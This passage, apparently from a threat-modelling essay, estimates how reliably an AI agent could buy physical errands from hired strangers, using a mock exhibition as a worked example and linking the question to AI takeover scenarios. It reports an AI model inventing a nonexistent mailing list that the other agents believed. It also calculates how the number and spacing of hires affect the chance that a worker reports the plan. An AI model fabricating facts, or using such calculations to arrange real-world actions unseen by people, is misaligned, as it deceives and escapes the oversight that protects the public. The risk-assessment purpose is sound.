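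Nobody seems to have measured what share of failed errands has a common cause, so "half" is a guess. Common-cause failure is a well-known problem in other fields. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen) dates the first guideline on modelling it to a 1975 study of reactor safety. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes shared causes as important contributors to risk at nuclear plants.

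AI agents can share a mistake too. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how a team of four agents organised a public event in San Francisco in June 2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people. The other agents accepted the claim as fact, and all four spent four days looking for the list, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed.

Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a model's repeated attempts at a task still tend to have the same result. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's tests, in which agents try the same task several times. In 83% of cases, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A model that checks its own instructions is therefore likely to catch fewer errors than its average accuracy suggests.

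Extra workers can also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons: a shared cause can defeat all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and people who feel safer may take more risks. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of the three.

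Two photographers who know about each other might both stay at home, each expecting the other to go, and an agent with a spare worker might choose both workers carelessly. However, Bunn points out in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that a larger group can also require two people to be present, so that nobody acts alone. An agent that keeps its workers apart avoids the first problem but can't use a two-person rule.

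### Spare workers, retries and partial success

A second worker can help with some steps but not others. Two people can photograph the same shopfront or each bring a crate of drinks. Only one person can collect a parcel, but a second can try if the first never turns up and the parcel is still there. If someone must be at a door at ten o'clock, a spare worker helps only if the agent hired them in advance. Once someone has used a single-entry ticket, the agent can't send a spare worker or retry.

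A retry costs less than hiring two people at the start, but it takes time. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* calls this the standby model, in which the spare part stays off until the first one fails. Suppose the ten steps must happen in order, each attempt takes a day and succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent recognises every failure that evening. The plan finishes in ten days 35% of the time. That rises to 70% with one spare day, 89% with two, and 99% with four. These figures hold only if a failed attempt does no damage and the agent doesn't repeat the mistake that caused it.

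Some plans don't need every step to succeed. NIST also describes systems that work as long as at least *r* of their *n* parts do. Suppose an agent wants photographs of ten different street markets and each photographer succeeds 65% of the time. The agent will get all ten about 1% of the time, but it will get at least five about 91% of the time, so the plan is fairly dependable if five are enough.

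### More people who might report it

Each extra hire adds someone who might notice something odd. If every hire carries a 2% chance of a report and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18 for ten hires, and 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33 for twenty

If any report stops the plan, a ten-step plan succeeds about 28% of the time with one worker per step and 60% with two independent workers per step. If half of the failures at each step have a cause that affects both workers, the success rate with two workers is 39%. A second worker per step therefore still helps at this rate of reporting, but reports reduce the benefit. Adding the second worker would lower the plan's chance of success if the chance of a report per hire rose above about 9% with independent workers, or 5% with the shared cause.

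The calculation oversimplifies reporting, because a platform may ignore a report and a repeated task can look more suspicious than a single one. Norman also notes that people are less likely to report a crime when there are more witnesses, but workers who don't know about one another have no reason to leave reporting to others.

The 2% reporting rate may also be far too high. Most harmless-looking tasks would probably prompt no report, since a courier delivering a cold drink has nothing to tell the police. At one report per 1,000 hires, twenty hires carry only a 2% risk of any report. The risk may also come almost entirely from one strange task. If that task has an 18% chance of being reported and the other nine have none, the plan's risk is 18%. Doubling the workers on the other nine adds nothing to it, though a model that gives every task the same average rate would predict an increase.

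An often-cited estimate of how often people leak secrets is much lower. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long conspiracies last and concluded that those with 1,000 or more members quickly fall apart. He used three exposed conspiracies to estimate a best-case leak rate of about 1 in 250,000 per member per year, according to Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* At that rate, a group of twenty would have less than a 0.01% chance of a leak in a year.

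In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Grimes accepted a reader's correction to how the model handles shrinking groups, but replied that his results assumed a constant number of members. The more serious problem is that his conspirators were all trying to keep a secret, whereas a hired stranger may talk freely about an errand or have nothing worth telling.

### A pop-up exhibition

Suppose an agent has a week to open a one-day photography exhibition in an empty shop. It needs ten errands done. Several resemble jobs that RentAHuman advertises, such as inspecting a storefront, collecting a package and documenting an event. The ranges below are guesses that roughly follow the earlier ranking of task types.

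| Errand | Needed to open? | Chance of true completion | What can protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the shop and photograph its walls | Yes | 80–95% | A second worker or a retry |
| Collect the key from the landlord | Yes | 75–95% | A retry, if the landlord still has a key |
| Collect the prints | Yes | 75–95% | A retry, if the prints are still there |
| Hang the prints | Yes | 70–90% | A retry |
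| Fit the lights | Yes | 70–90% | A retry |
| Open the door at ten on Saturday | Yes | 75–95% | A second worker, hired in advance |
| Bring chairs, bring drinks, hold a sign outside, photograph the visitors | No | 75–95% each | The exhibition can open without them |

The chance of success depends heavily on how the agent defines success and how it prepares. Starting with the third row, each row adds one change to the row above it.

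| Plan | Lowest rates | Highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| All ten errands must succeed | 5% | 54% |
| Only the six necessary errands must succeed | 17% | 66% |
| The agent can retry each of the first five once | 52% | 92% |
| It also hires a second person to open the door | 66% | 97% |
| There is a 5% chance that it gives everyone the wrong date | 62% | 92% |

Dropping the requirement for chairs and drinks costs nothing. The retries help most, but only if the agent starts early enough and notices each failure. With retries in place, the door is the step most likely to fail, if the highest rates are right. Hiring more workers would not fix the wrong date, but having a person read the instructions before the agent sends them might.

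### Firms, employees, supporters and robots

AI agents organised an event of roughly this size at a San Francisco venue on 13 June 2026 without hiring ten strangers. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, which was written by an AI model and may contain errors, says that an event organiser, Larissa Schiavo, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and tested the equipment. When her printer broke, she went to a print shop. Hours before the event, Anthropic suspended access to one of the models because of a US export control order, and the remaining agents continued without it. Another agent stalled twice in front of the audience. Only 15 guests came, although more than 70 had said they would.

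A single capable helper therefore did much of the work that the exhibition plan divides among strangers. She could solve problems without waiting for new instructions, but if she had fallen ill, many of the errands would have failed at once. A standing employee has the same strengths and weaknesses, and also learns the job over time. But Andon Market showed that an employee needs a legal employer and a manager who keeps track.

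Committed supporters may improvise, work without pay and keep quiet, but a supporter who knows the whole plan can reveal more of it than a courier can. Supporters are the most important helpers in Karnofsky's scenario, but crowd-market data can't show how many an AI system could recruit. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* objects that takeover scenarios seldom examine how an AI would manipulate large groups of people.

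For an ordinary request, the best choice is often an ordinary firm. A print shop can deliver the pictures, and an event company can supply the fitters, the chairs and a replacement for anyone who is ill. The agent then manages two orders instead of ten workers. An analyst who considered only crowd hires would underestimate what a customer with money and a harmless purpose could get done. A customer with something to hide gains less from using firms, as with a managed service.

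Robots don't become suspicious or skip work to save effort, but they are scarce and still limited. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra said manufacturers were producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which were not yet very useful. She thought their software was a bigger problem than their bodies. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that even if robots' abilities improved overnight, factories would need time to build more of them.

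That delay matters less for robots that people already own, which are the subject of RAND's warning about software updates. A faulty update could also disable every robot with the same software at once, so their failures are not independent.

### How to enter hired labour in a threat model

No published threat model seems to estimate how reliably an AI agent could buy physical work. Krook treats hiring as something that either works or doesn't. Mehta and Deshkumar compare the new marketplaces to services that solve CAPTCHAs for software. The comparison holds for ease of ordering but not for reliability, because an errand is harder to check and slower to repeat than a CAPTCHA.

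The closest worked examples concern computer crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds each scenario from the number of attackers, how often they try, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm it would do. It first estimates the risk with little or no use of AI, then how much AI adds. An estimate of added risk from hired labour should likewise count only the difference an agent makes, because people could already pay strangers to run errands before AI agents existed.

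*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists the tactics an attack requires and gives each a probability of success. In such a model, each type of task done by hired people would have its own range of probabilities. Where data are scarce, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends structured expert judgement and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range thousands of times and records the results.

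The simulation's result also depends on whether the rates vary together. For the exhibition's six necessary errands without retries, if each rate varies independently, with every value in its range equally likely, the plan's chance of success falls between about 26% and 44% in nine draws out of ten. But all six rates depend on the same city and platform, so if one is lower than expected, the others probably are too. If they rise and fall together completely, the range widens to 18% to 62%.

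The analyst should also separate the agent's errors from the workers'. Suppose that on each step the agent avoids serious mistakes 90% of the time, and when it does, the workers succeed 80% of the time. A ten-step plan then succeeds about 4% of the time. With a better model that avoids serious mistakes 99% of the time, the plan would succeed about 10% of the time, but even a perfect agent would reach only 11%. An analyst who treated the plan's success rate as a measure of AI capability alone would wrongly expect better models to keep raising it.

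Scores on long AI tests don't directly give the agent's part of the estimate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would then complete 20-minute tasks about 80% of the time. Zhao reports that Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao also shows that one attempt at each of many tasks can't establish that the risk falls, because the tasks differ in difficulty. An analyst needs repeated attempts at the hiring work itself, including writing instructions and choosing applicants.

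Finally, the analyst has to decide whether the scenario needs every step to succeed or only one of several attempts. Ten required steps that each succeed 10% of the time will almost never all succeed. But if one success is enough, ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each will produce at least one 65% of the time. If all ten use the same faulty instructions, the chance of any success could be close to zero.
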